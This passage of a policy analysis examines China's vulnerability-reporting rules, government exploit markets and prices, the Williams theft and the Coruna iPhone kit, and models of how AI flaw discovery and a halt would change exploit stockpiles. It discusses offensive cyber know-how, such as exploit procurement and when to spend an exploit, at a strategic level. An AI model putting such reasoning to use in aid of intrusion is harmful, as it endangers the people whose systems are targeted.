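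Those totals are quotas, and nobody outside the system has counted the actual submissions. Companies may fall short, send duplicates or fill their quotas with flaws in obscure products. Even so, 1,955 is about sixty times the 32 or so new cases that the American board may have handled in fiscal 2023. The public learns nothing from the submissions, since every entry the MSS publishes in this database can be traced to information that was already public. Cary and Del Rosso judge that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws it receives for offensive use. They base this on the agency's mission and past conduct, and the inference is reasonable because an intelligence agency with a hacking arm has a strong reason to check whether it can use them.

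The 2021 rules openly encourage people who find vulnerabilities to report them to four databases, one of which belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center. Western researchers identify the center as part of the Ministry of State Security (MSS).

### The evidence of espionage

The most direct evidence that the MSS has held flaws back predates the rules. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the MSS's database was slow to list some critical flaws, which hackers working for the agency had probably been using in the meantime. The following year it reported that the MSS had altered past records to conceal the delays. Cary and Del Rosso add that the database's monthly reports now stop at November 2017, the month Recorded Future published one of its findings. This is good evidence of how the MSS treated flaws that people gave it voluntarily,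 but it doesn't show what happens to reports that makers must now file with a different ministry.

Microsoft made the best-known claim about the 2021 rules. In its annual security report for 2022, which SecurityWeek quotes, the company found more use of zero-days by groups based in China and judged that this "likely reflects the first full year of China's vulnerability disclosure requirements". In its blog post *Nation-state cyberattacks become more brazen as authoritarian leaders ramp up aggression* (2022), Microsoft said more cautiously that China's collection of such flaws "appears to have increased". Microsoft investigates attacks on its customers around the world, so its count of which groups used which zero-days deserves some weight, but its explanation for the increase is much weaker. Risky Biz News, a security newsletter, noted that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory and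 that Microsoft offered five zero-days only as possible examples. To confirm the link, someone would have to show that a maker reported one of those flaws to the ministry before Chinese hackers used it.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Most of the data in Microsoft (2022) is for years that run from July to June, and the rules were in force for only ten months of the latest one. The number of zero-days publicly disclosed worldwide that year was about the same as the record set the year before. Chinese groups may have accounted for more of them, but they could have found the flaws themselves, bought them or received them from the MSS's contractors.

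Cary and Del Rosso's own evidence about the rules comes from industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company that was filing its own flaws with the ministry told them that it got no reports back about flaws others had found in its products, and that it was receiving far fewer reports from China than before. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry isn't passing reports on to the makers. They also say that part of the fall in published flaws may have a more innocent explanation, because CNCERT now has to wait for a patch before it publishes. Makers and the public were probably learning less, but the figures don't show that anyone used the missing flaws to break into a power station.

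Chats leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest that the state also gets vulnerabilities from hacking contests. In 2017, China stopped its researchers from entering foreign contests, and they began to compete at home, notably in the Tianfu Cup. In the leaked chats, which Insurance Journal (2025) describes, i-Soon employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from that contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs for the Atlantic Council, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chats suggest that hacking contractors expected to get flaws through the police. Because those flaws came from a contest, the leak is not evidence about the two-day rule.

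This evidence suggests that Chinese intelligence agencies probably use the ministry's reports. The commission that advises Congress states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's findings support that claim for the older database, but it is still an inference for the mandatory reports.

### Alibaba and Log4j

In the most famous case under the rules, the ministry received the report only after the flaw was public and a fix was available. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that programmers have built into thousands of programs to record what those programs do. It let attackers run their own code on a huge number of machines. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j, about the flaw. It became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fix the next day.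 The Chinese embassy told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated the episode, that Alibaba reported the flaw to the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache.

Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, according to Chinese press reports cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. In Caixin Global's *Alibaba concedes it was slow to report software bug* (2021), the company said that its engineer had followed industry practice and that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was. The Chinese government never publicly explained the penalty and did not answer when the American panel asked about it.

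The penalty is surprising because Apache maintains Log4j, and the rules only encourage companies to report flaws in other people's software. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* relays this point from the South China Morning Post. Perhaps the partnership carried its own obligations. Officials could also have argued that Alibaba had built Log4j into its own products and so had to report the flaw as their maker. Either way, other Chinese companies would have learned that not reporting a flaw to the ministry is risky even when the law seems to allow it.

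If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, the state would have known about one of the worst flaws in years for two weeks before it was fixed. This worried the American panel, which also feared that Chinese researchers would become reluctant to warn foreign projects. Even after looking at classified information, the panel found no confirmed use of the flaw by Chinese state hackers before it became public. The earliest activity, on 1 and 2 December, looked like someone testing the engineer's demonstration code. The case is therefore evidence that companies are under pressure to report flaws, but it is little evidence of what the state does with the reports.

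### The possible benefit to defenders

Early warning can help defenders as well as spies. A security company that knows about an unpatched flaw can write a rule that detects attempts to exploit it. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry's database could give China a real defensive advantage if enough companies can read it. The ministry also helps makers of mobile apps repair their products. Microsoft gives security companies in many countries advance notice of important flaws it is about to patch.

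The same paper questions whether defence fully explains the system. Most makers patch within days, which leaves little time to organise a national defence around a report. Moussouris warned in 2021 that a central store of unpatched flaws invites theft, and her company later gave the same warning about Gold Eagle. The NSA, for instance, would have good reason to try to break into China's store.

### Disclosure after Mythos

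In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compares American companies that had Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese companies that did not. The comparison would have been spoiled if China had responded to the model by allowing fewer flaws to become public, so Mosk tested for this.

If Beijing had tightened its control over vulnerability reports, Chinese makers would have published fewer flaws in their own products. A larger share would have come out through independent bodies abroad, which assign public identifiers to flaws without the maker's cooperation. Researchers, who earn credit and money from publication, would have lost interest in Chinese products. Mosk looked for these signs in the international register of vulnerabilities and a Chinese national database, comparing the six months before the model's launch in April 2026 with the six months after.

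| Monthly average, products of Chinese companies | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws made public | 157 | 193 |
| Identifier issued by the Chinese maker | 46 | 62 |
| Identifier issued by an independent body | 99 | 123 |
| Published only in the Chinese database | 12 | 8 |
| Independent researchers credited | 50 | 57 |

None of the signs appeared. Chinese makers published more, the independent bodies' share barely changed, from 63% to 61%, and more outside researchers received credit. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw did rise, from 1.6 days to 8.1, but it had been 7.9 days in 2024, and Mosk considers these timing figures weak evidence. Entries that appeared only in the Chinese database had already become rare before the launch, so a new restriction there would have been hard to detect.

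As Mosk acknowledges, public data cannot reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database. The test also covers only flaws in Chinese companies' products. Flaws that Chinese researchers find in American products are probably worth more to the MSS, and the state could have kept more of those without changing the table's numbers.

### Flaws that Chinese AI systems find

Mosk reports that China has not amended the 2021 regulations, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists them among the current rules. But China has amended the Cybersecurity Law, which sits above them. CISTEC's *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), a briefing from a Japanese trade-controls organisation, describes the amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026. They raise penalties and extend the law's reach abroad. In a new clause on AI, the state promises to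 support research and computing power, calls for risk monitoring, and encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

A maker's duty to report a flaw begins when it learns of the flaw, however it was found. If Huawei runs a model over its own router software and confirms a flaw, it has two days to report it. If a Chinese security company runs the same model over Windows, it may tell Microsoft and is encouraged to tell the state. If the company also belongs to the MSS's support programme, it has a yearly quota, which a good model makes much easier to meet. The state has prepared for automated discovery for years. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary 2021) describes government-backed contests to automate finding, patching and exploiting flaws.

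Anthropic's backlog suggests that unconfirmed findings will pile up in China too. The rules require makers to verify suspected flaws immediately, but a company with 20,000 candidates could reasonably say that it hasn't yet learned of most of the flaws. Large numbers of confirmed reports would trouble the ministry less than they would trouble the American board, because the ministry can simply receive them, while the board has to decide what to do with each flaw. In 2019 an institute that now helps oversee the ministry's database hired a company to build a system that checks flaws and scores their severity automatically, so officials could pick out the most serious.

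The ban on sending details abroad would complicate an international halt. A Chinese laboratory could not legally show a foreign inspector new flaws its model had found in other companies' products. It could still show that the model solves a benchmark of known flaws, but that is much weaker evidence of what the model can do.

Flaws found by American models can also reach the Chinese government. Cary and Del Rosso read the rules as covering any company that does business in China, and they found a handful of foreign firms on the ministry's list of companies that report flaws in their own industrial products. If an American maker uses Mythos to find a flaw in a product it sells in China, it may have to tell the ministry before its patch is ready. It is unclear how many foreign makers comply.

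### What a halt would cost each side

Cary told The Record that China's rules work as if the United States had ordered every company and researcher to report flaws to CISA, its civilian cyber defence agency, and then told the CIA and NSA to become partners in the database. Without such an order, US agencies must find or buy most of their flaws, or wait for someone to share them, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process then governs which ones they keep. The duties in China's 2021 rules fall mainly on companies and researchers, and none of the duties Duan and Xie list stops an agency from using a reported flaw before it is patched.

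The same halt would therefore affect the United States and China differently. If both governments suspended public access to the best bug-finding models but exempted their intelligence agencies, the NSA would keep its model and its existing exploits would last longer. The MSS would get the same benefits, but it would receive reports of fewer flaws because the companies that supply it would lose their models. Beijing would then have a reason to ask that the exemption also cover the MSS's 151 support companies, which would leave much of China's security industry outside the halt.

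If a halt made no exemption for intelligence agencies, the MSS and the NSA would both lose their AI models. The MSS could still draw on more than a thousand human researchers at its support companies, and product makers would still have to report any vulnerabilities they found without AI. American officials could fairly object that China had given up less, although the NSA also employs skilled people and can buy exploits.

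A training halt would disturb both systems less at first, because the NSA and the Chinese companies would keep the models they have. If only the United States stopped training, Chinese developers could keep improving the models that Chinese companies use. If the improved models found more flaws, the existing two-day rule would require the companies to report some of them to the state.

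## How governments buy exploits

Some intelligence agencies find many flaws themselves but also buy exploits. Governments without skilled hackers buy nearly all of theirs. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study, cites Google's finding that companies selling to governments were behind about half of the zero-days it caught in use in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 spyware vendors topped Google's list, ahead of any state, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*. A halt that ignored this trade would miss much of the supply of exploits.

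### From researcher to agency

Suppose a freelance researcher in Vienna had spotted the missing check in Courier before the NSA's analyst did. He would still have to work out whether anyone can exploit it, on which versions, and whether a failed attempt would alert the server's owner. Courier is an easy target, but for a widely used product with modern defences, DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that this work takes six to eighteen months, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. A single flaw is rarely enough to take over a current phone, so the attacker needs an exploit chain, in which, for example, one exploit runs code in the browser and others break out of it and take control of the operating system. The interviewees guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, but only a few hundred at most can do it well.

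The researcher then needs a buyer. Agencies don't advertise, so unless he knows the right official, he sells to a broker, who may sell to another. The last seller is often a large defence contractor such as L3Harris or RTX, because classified contracts require security clearances and audited accounts that small firms struggle to get. These requirements also keep most foreigners from bidding, but the interviewees say foreigners' exploits still reach American agencies, through extra middlemen and at a higher price.

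A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. In that example, middlemen take about 90% of the money, though they spend some of it on testing and further engineering.

Researchers and the governments that receive their exploits may never learn each other's identities. In an interview with Lawfare, DeSombre Bernsen described middlemen selling to other middlemen until the customers no longer trust what they are buying. If an agency discovers that someone else has the flaw it bought, the seller can say that another researcher found it independently, and the agency can't check. She concludes that governments can almost never be sure a purchased exploit is unique.

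### What the contract covers

Emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show in detail how contracts for exploits work. The buyer specifies which versions of the software the exploit must work on and tests it on delivery. The buyer then pays in instalments, which stop if the software's maker patches the flaw.

Suppose an agency agrees to pay the Viennese researcher $600,000 for the Courier exploit, with $200,000 due once it passes the test and $50,000 a month for eight months after that. If Harrow patches Courier after three months, the researcher receives $350,000 and loses the rest. The instalments move much of the risk of rediscovery from the agency to the seller. They also give him a reason not to sell the exploit again, since every extra user makes it more likely that somebody will notice the attack and Harrow will fix the flaw.

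Reliable exploits cost more because a failed exploit can leave traces on the target's machine. American agencies often want a third party to measure how often an exploit fails. The software's maker may patch the flaw during testing, and the tester is sometimes one of the seller's competitors, who could steal the idea.

Some customers buy exploits as a service. A government with skilled staff can subscribe to everything a company finds in a year. Vendors of finished spyware, such as the Israeli firm NSO Group, instead promise to keep their product working for an agreed period. According to the Atlantic Council's article, the vendor has to supply another exploit when a patch breaks one, and NSO reportedly kept several in reserve for this.

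Secrecy makes the market wasteful. Some American agencies refuse to say what they want to break into, so a firm can spend a year on an exploit that nobody buys. Others have bought a firm's whole catalogue to hide their interest in one item, though rising prices have probably made this rarer. Agencies seldom buy jointly, and some object when their supplier sells to another part of the same government. DeSombre Bernsen says that every purchased flaw goes through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process unless an agency gets a waiver. That is hard to reconcile with the process's charter, which excludes flaws bought under secrecy agreements.

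### Advertised prices and actual payments

A few brokers publish the most they will pay.

| Date | Broker | Top advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium (United States) | $1 million for an iPhone exploit chain |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for an iPhone chain that needs no click |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million for an Android chain that needs no click |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero (Russia) | $20 million for an iPhone or Android chain |
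| April 2024 | Crowdfense (United Arab Emirates) | $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain |

The rise in advertised prices fits the interviewees' account of phones becoming harder to break into. But these prices are maximums for the rarest exploits, and a broker can advertise a huge sum to attract attention without ever paying it. Operation Zero's $20 million offer was a hundred times its previous one. It paid $1.3 million for eight stolen tools, about $160,000 each, in the only set of purchases for which the US government has published a figure. Each tool may have been only one part of an exploit chain, so the comparison with advertised prices is rough.

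Governments reveal even less about what they spend. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had budgeted $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities in 2013. At Crowdfense's maximum 2024 price for an iPhone exploit chain, that would pay for three. DeSombre Bernsen reports that individual American agencies receive millions of dollars for offensive tools, that their budgets have stagnated while prices have risen, and that one important purchase can use up most of a year's budget.

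### The American and Chinese supply systems

DeSombre Bernsen mainly argues that the United States spends heavily on a few stealthy exploits, while China collects many and uses each for longer. American agencies worry a great deal about getting caught, but Chinese agencies worry less because indictments and sanctions have rarely hurt the people in charge. Chinese agencies therefore keep using an exploit after it has been discovered.

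Her best example is a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server. A Chinese group began exploiting it two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft on 5 January 2021. Several more Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day. Analysts she interviewed think China gives new exploits to its best teams first and passes them down once defenders notice. The timing fits that theory, but it doesn't show whether the first group was given the exploit, found the flaw itself or stole it from the researcher.

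China also buys in a more decentralised way. Provincial and city police forces sign their own contracts, and i-Soon, the contractor whose chats leaked, listed more than fifty government clients. The state pays contractors badly but tolerates a lot from them, including some crime against foreigners. Large technology companies such as Huawei and Qihoo 360 supply the Chinese military, whereas American ones mostly hinder their own government. For example, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, shut down several Western counter-terrorism operations in 2020 and 2021 by exposing the flaws they relied on.

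DeSombre Bernsen's comparison is stronger on the United States than on China. Risky Business' *Comparing the American and Chinese 0day Pipelines* calls the American half excellent because she interviewed officials and exploit sellers from the United States and its closest intelligence allies. For China she relies more on leaks and on analysts outside the country. Many of her interviewees would benefit from her recommendations, which include larger budgets for buying exploits.

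She also wants the US government to set up its own broker and fund more research into using AI to find flaws. When she did her interviews in the winter of 2024–25, American intelligence agencies were experimenting with AI mostly in-house, and public money for AI in cybersecurity went mainly to defence. One exception was INGOTS, a Pentagon research programme to automate building exploit chains. She discloses that her husband manages it.

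### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

American procurement favours large contractors staffed by former intelligence officers, partly because agencies trust them. According to Lawfare, one such officer, Peter Williams, worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, then joined one of the two small companies that became Trenchant, the exploit-development arm of L3Harris. He later became Trenchant's general manager.

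Over three years from 2022, Williams stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury items.

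The prosecutors named neither his employer nor the broker. SecurityWeek reports that the State Department identified the broker as Operation Zero on the day of his sentencing, when it and the Treasury imposed sanctions on the company and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* notes that this was the first use of a law against the theft of American intellectual property. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), but did not say who that was.

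Williams's contracts looked much like legitimate ones. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes a payment for each initial sale and periodic payments for follow-on support. A prosecutor put the total at "up to $4 million", probably the amount the contracts promised. The State Department says Operation Zero paid $1.3 million. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times what he received. A thief can profit by selling an exploit for far less than it is worth to its owner, so paying legitimate sellers high prices doesn't do much to prevent theft.

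### The Coruna iPhone kit

A week later, on 3 March 2026, Google described a set of iPhone hacking tools that had passed through at least three groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) says the kit contained 23 exploits, forming five complete chains, for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google first detected parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it against chosen targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies hid it in Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites, where it stole cryptocurrency from any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone.

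Apple had fixed the browser flaw more than a year before Google recovered it in February 2025. The Russian group and the criminals were therefore using at least one n-day against people who hadn't updated their phones. Google thinks the case points to an active market in "second hand" exploits, but it doesn't know how the kit changed hands and doesn't name a developer.

iVerify, a phone-security company that had been tracking the Coruna kit independently, states outright in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) that the United States built it. Its co-founder Rocky Cole was slightly more cautious in an interview with WIRED, calling the tools "very likely" American. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes that interview and a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna.

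Kaspersky, a Russian security company, disagrees. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky uncovered in 2023 and that some experts have linked to the US government. *Inside the Coruna Mystery* (2026) reports Kaspersky's objection that two developers can exploit the same flaw without sharing any code. This answers the argument from Triangulation well, but it doesn't address the former employees' account. The kit's comments are in fluent English, which is consistent with an American, British or Australian developer. On balance, Trenchant probably built some of Coruna, though no government has confirmed it.

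Williams may have sold Coruna to Operation Zero, which may then have sold it to Russian spies. VPN Central's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* treats this as likely. The dates are consistent with this, and Operation Zero openly sells to the Russian government. But prosecutors have not said which tools Williams stole, and Google has not said where the Russian group got its copy.

### AI and the price of an exploit

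Public evidence from 2026 on how AI has affected this market is limited. The Atlantic Council's article argues that AI will make zero-days much cheaper and quicker to find, which would let existing spyware firms grow and new ones enter. It adds that demand might fall as states build their own tools. These predictions are reasonable, but the article gives no prices, and its claim that spyware firms are especially well placed to benefit is based on how many zero-days they already use.

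Coruna is poor evidence for the article's claim that AI is helping less skilled groups use advanced tools. The criminals got its exploits second-hand. The exploits target software from 2023 and earlier, and Google's description suggests that expert engineers wrote them. AI may have helped the criminals write the easier part, the cryptocurrency-stealing program that the kit installed. Google says some comments in that program looked as if a language model had written them, and it mentions no other trace of AI.

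AI could push exploit prices up or down. If models make exploits easier to produce, sellers will have to charge less. If software makers use models to find and patch flaws sooner, working exploits could become scarcer and more expensive, though it is disputed whether exploitable flaws will run out. The effect of faster patching would appear early in instalment contracts, because sellers who expect a patch within weeks will demand more money up front.

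### What buyers and sellers would want from a halt

Exploit contractors earn their money from a skill that perhaps a few hundred people have. A model that gives an untrained engineer a working exploit overnight threatens that income, so some contractors might quietly welcome a training halt, since it would at least prevent the next model. They would benefit most from a suspension of public access that exempted firms with government contracts, because it would keep the model from potential competitors. They would do worst if only agencies were exempt, since the NSA could then do for itself the work it now pays Trenchant to do.

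A model could replace some of an agency's purchases and avoid several of the problems that come with them. The agency would pay no commission, and if it ran the model in-house, it wouldn't have to tell a broker which product it wants to attack. Fewer outside employees would be able to do what Williams did, though the NSA's loss of its tools to the Shadow Brokers shows that agencies leak too. Someone would still have to test the exploits and keep them working.

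Agencies that replaced purchased exploits with AI would also find a later halt harder to accept. DeSombre Bernsen found that most exploit researchers already leave the profession within ten years, and that graduates need a year or more of training before they can produce anything a firm can sell. If agencies stop buying for a few years, many of these people will find other work and few will replace them. An agency that lost its model in 2027 could probably go back to its old suppliers, but by 2032 it might have none left and would object much more strongly to a suspension of access.

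Many smaller states now depend on foreign spyware companies, which can raise their prices, lose their export licences or stop serving a customer. A capable AI model would let some of these states build their own tools. If the United States and China agreed to suspend everyone else's access to such models, these states would still depend on the spyware companies and would have little reason to help enforce the agreement.

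The exploit trade would also give agencies a way around a halt. If a treaty forbade the NSA and the MSS to use models above a certain ability, a company in a country outside the treaty could keep using one and sell the resulting exploits to a broker, who would sell them to a contractor, who would sell them to an agency. The agency would then have the model's output without breaking the treaty. A ban on buying such exploits would be hard to enforce, because agencies often can't tell who found a flaw, let alone whether a model did. Sanctions on the sellers would help only partly. According to the State Department, Zelenyuk had set up a second company in the United Arab Emirates to get around them.

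## What AI discovery does to the value of a stockpile

A stockpile grows when the agency finds, buys or receives new exploits, and shrinks when outsiders find the flaws they exploit or software makers replace the code that contained them. AI speeds up both gains and losses, so the effect of a halt on the stockpile's size depends on which it speeds up more. Before AI, researchers had measured only the losses.

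### How long exploits lasted before AI

The seven-year figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. They studied more than 200 exploits that one private company had held between 2002 and 2016. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of them. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret, so the company could not have told in advance which of its exploits would last.

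Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure the same year in *Taking Stock*. They collected more than 4,300 flaws from the records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and counted how often two people had reported the same one. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws were found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the share was about 20% after 90 days.

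The two studies looked at different flaws and counted rediscovery differently. Ablon and Bogart studied a company's collection of flaws worth turning into exploits, and few other people will find a flaw that takes rare skill to find. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws that somebody had reported to the maker, and many reporters search the same popular products with the same automated tools. Ablon and Bogart's RAND data included a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public, so it would have missed a Chinese agency that found one of the company's flaws and kept quiet. Makers' records include duplicate reports that never became public, but they miss anyone who would have found the flaw after the patch.

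The RAND figure is probably the better guide for a secret stockpile built by human experts. AI makes the higher figure more relevant, because an agency that searches with a commercial model uses the same tool as everyone else.

### When to use a stored exploit

How long an exploit will last affects when an agency should use it. *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the University of Michigan, models this decision with two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that an exploit left unused now will still work next month. Stealth, S, is the chance that an exploit used now will still work next month. S is normally lower than P because the target may notice the attack.

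Let V be what a working exploit is worth to the agency from next month onwards. Using it today brings today's gain plus S × V, where S is the chance that the exploit still works next month if it is used now. Waiting brings P × V, where P is the chance that it still works next month if it is not used now. The agency should therefore use the exploit whenever today's gain is greater than (P − S) × V. Axelrod and Iliev also discount future gains, which makes waiting a little less attractive.

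Suppose the NSA's Courier exploit will work only once. The agency can use it today on a trade delegation, which is worth 3 units, or save it for a summit in a year, which is worth 10. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, this one has an 87% chance of surviving until the summit, so waiting is worth 8.7 units. If exploits last six months on average, the chance is 14% and waiting is worth only 1.4 units, so the agency should attack the trade delegation today.

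When exploits stay usable for less time, agencies are pushed to use them sooner and on less important targets. Each use risks exposing the exploit, which shortens its usable life further. China's services, which already use exploits freely, would make this change more easily than American ones. Even if a wave of patches is only expected, an agency has a reason to use its exploits before the patches arrive.

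### How finds and losses set the size of a stockpile

Suppose an agency adds *f* new exploits a year and loses them at a rate *λ* (the Greek letter lambda). If it holds *N* exploits, it loses *λN* a year. When the stockpile is small the agency gains more than it loses, and when it is large the losses are greater. The stockpile stops changing when *f* = *λN*, so it settles at

*N* = *f* / *λ*.

The average exploit then lasts 1/*λ* years. An average life of 6.9 years gives a loss rate of 0.145, so about 13.5% of the exploits held on 1 January no longer work a year later. A loss rate can be greater than 1. At *λ* = 2, the average exploit lasts six months, and 86% of those held on 1 January stop working within a year.

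The formula assumes that old exploits are as likely to fail as new ones. The RAND data fit that assumption fairly well. At a constant loss rate of 0.145 a year, a quarter of exploits should fail within 2.0 years and a quarter should last more than 9.6 years. Ablon and Bogart found 1.5 and 9.5 years.

A real stock of secret flaws has also had a loss rate of about 2. Krebs on Security (2013) describes research by Stefan Frei on two companies that bought flaws to report them to the makers. The companies published 1,026 flaws between 2010 and 2012, on average 187 days after buying them. That is 342 flaws a year with a loss rate of 1.95, so the two companies together would have held about 175 unpublished flaws at any time. A loss rate of 2 is therefore very high for an agency, because it means the agency's flaws disappear about as quickly as if someone had reported each one to the maker on the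 day the agency found it.

### Four cases

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the agencies knows the real ones. Before AI, an agency adds 20 exploits a year and loses them at a rate of 0.145 per year. With AI, it adds 200 a year, but its loss rate rises to 2 because outsiders have AI too. In the last column, every case starts from the 100 exploits the agency holds when everyone has AI.

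| Who can use AI models | New exploits a year | Loss rate | Stockpile settles at | Stockpile after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0.145 | 138 | 105 |
| Everyone | 200 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the agency | 200 | 0.145 | 1,379 | 273 |
| Everyone except the agency | 20 | 2 | 10 | 22 |

The agency does best by far if a halt stops outsiders and exempts it, and worst if the halt binds only the agency. Those two results hold for any numbers in which AI raises both finds and losses. A universal halt and no halt are much closer, and either can leave the agency with more exploits. In the table, it ends up with 138 under a universal halt and 100 without one. But if AI raises the loss rate only to 1, the agency has 200 exploits without a halt, 62 more than under a universal halt.

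A universal halt therefore helps the stockpile only if AI multiplies losses more than it multiplies finds. The halt helps in the table, where AI multiplies finds by 10 and losses by nearly 14. If the loss rate were 1, AI would multiply losses by only about 7, and the halt would hurt the stockpile. The two effects cancel at a loss rate of 1.45.

The last column shows that a halt would hurt the agency sooner than it would help. An agency that loses its models while outsiders keep theirs is down to 22 exploits after a year. An exempt agency's old exploits now last a long time, but it still adds only 200 a year, so it needs about five years to get past 750. A universal halt that lasted one year would gain the agency about five exploits, so it would have little reason to lobby for one.

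These cases all assume that the halt takes existing models away, so they describe access suspensions. A training halt would keep both rates at their levels on the day it began, rather than returning them to earlier ones. If everyone has AI, the agency stays at 100 exploits. Whether it gains from the halt depends on what the next models would have done. If they had raised finds to 300 and the loss rate to 4, the stockpile would have fallen to 75, so the agency is better off with the halt. If they had raised finds to 600 with the same loss rate, the stockpile would have grown to 150, so the agency is worse off.

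Even a universal suspension would not immediately restore the old loss rate. Anthropic alone had nearly 38,000 candidate flaws on its list in November 2026, most of them unchecked, and people can keep checking and patching those without a model. The agency would presumably have its own backlog.

### What a count leaves out

An agency wants exploits that get it into particular targets, not a large number for its own sake. Suppose it cares about 50 products and its finds fall on them at random. With 10 exploits it can expect to have at least one for only 9 of the products, with 100 for 43, with 138 for 47, and with 1,379 for all 50. The exemption therefore adds much less to the agency's access than to its number of exploits, but an agency that is halted alone still loses most of its access.

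The rate of new finds also matters more than the stockpile when a target is unexpected. An agency without an exploit for a product can expect one in about three months if it makes 200 finds a year, but in two and a half years if it makes 20. An agency with a good model needs a smaller stockpile because it can search for a way in when it wants one.

A chain of exploits used to break into a phone fails when any one of the exploits does. If three exploits each last 6.9 years on average and the agency has no spares, the chain lasts an average of 2.3 years. If each exploit's loss rate rises to 2 a year, the chain lasts an average of two months. AI could therefore leave an agency with more exploits but fewer working ways into a phone.

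Agencies will also lose exploits for some kinds of flaw sooner than others. Mosk explains that AI systems are best at finding memory-safety flaws, such as Courier's missing length check, because the resulting crash lets the model confirm the flaw easily. These made up 36% of the flaws published in the products of the first companies with Mythos. No automatic test can confirm a missing permission check or a weakness in how a program handles logins, so exploits for flaws like those should last longer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the types of flaws people discover.

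Makers can remove a whole class of flaw at once, including flaws that nobody has found yet. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Jack Cable, who worked on the US government's Secure by Design guidance, estimated that nearly all the flaws AI models find belong to familiar classes. If Harrow rewrote Courier in a programming language that checks lengths automatically, the NSA's exploit would stop working even though Harrow never learned of the flaw. The formula spreads losses evenly over the year, but a rewrite like this could disable a dozen exploits in a day.

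### Whether different searches find the same flaws

An agency that uses one AI model to find flaws will quickly lose its exclusive knowledge of them if people using another model usually find the same ones. If the models usually find different flaws, both groups can search hard without rediscovering much of what the other has found.

According to PentesterLab (2026), Anthropic ran an experiment in 2026 in which it gave 45 AI agents their own machines and a shared forum and told them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Other agents searched separately, each in a part of the code the researchers had assigned. The cooperating agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

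A small overlap between two searches suggests that many flaws remain. Suppose each search finds 100 flaws at random. If 50 are the same, each search has found about half of the flaws, so the total is about 200. If only 5 are the same, each has found about a twentieth, so the total is about 2,000. Lawfare calls these cases sparse and dense, and points out that fixing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six but not if there are 6,000. When flaws are dense, the ones an agency holds stay secret for a long time, because outsiders are unlikely to find those particular ones.

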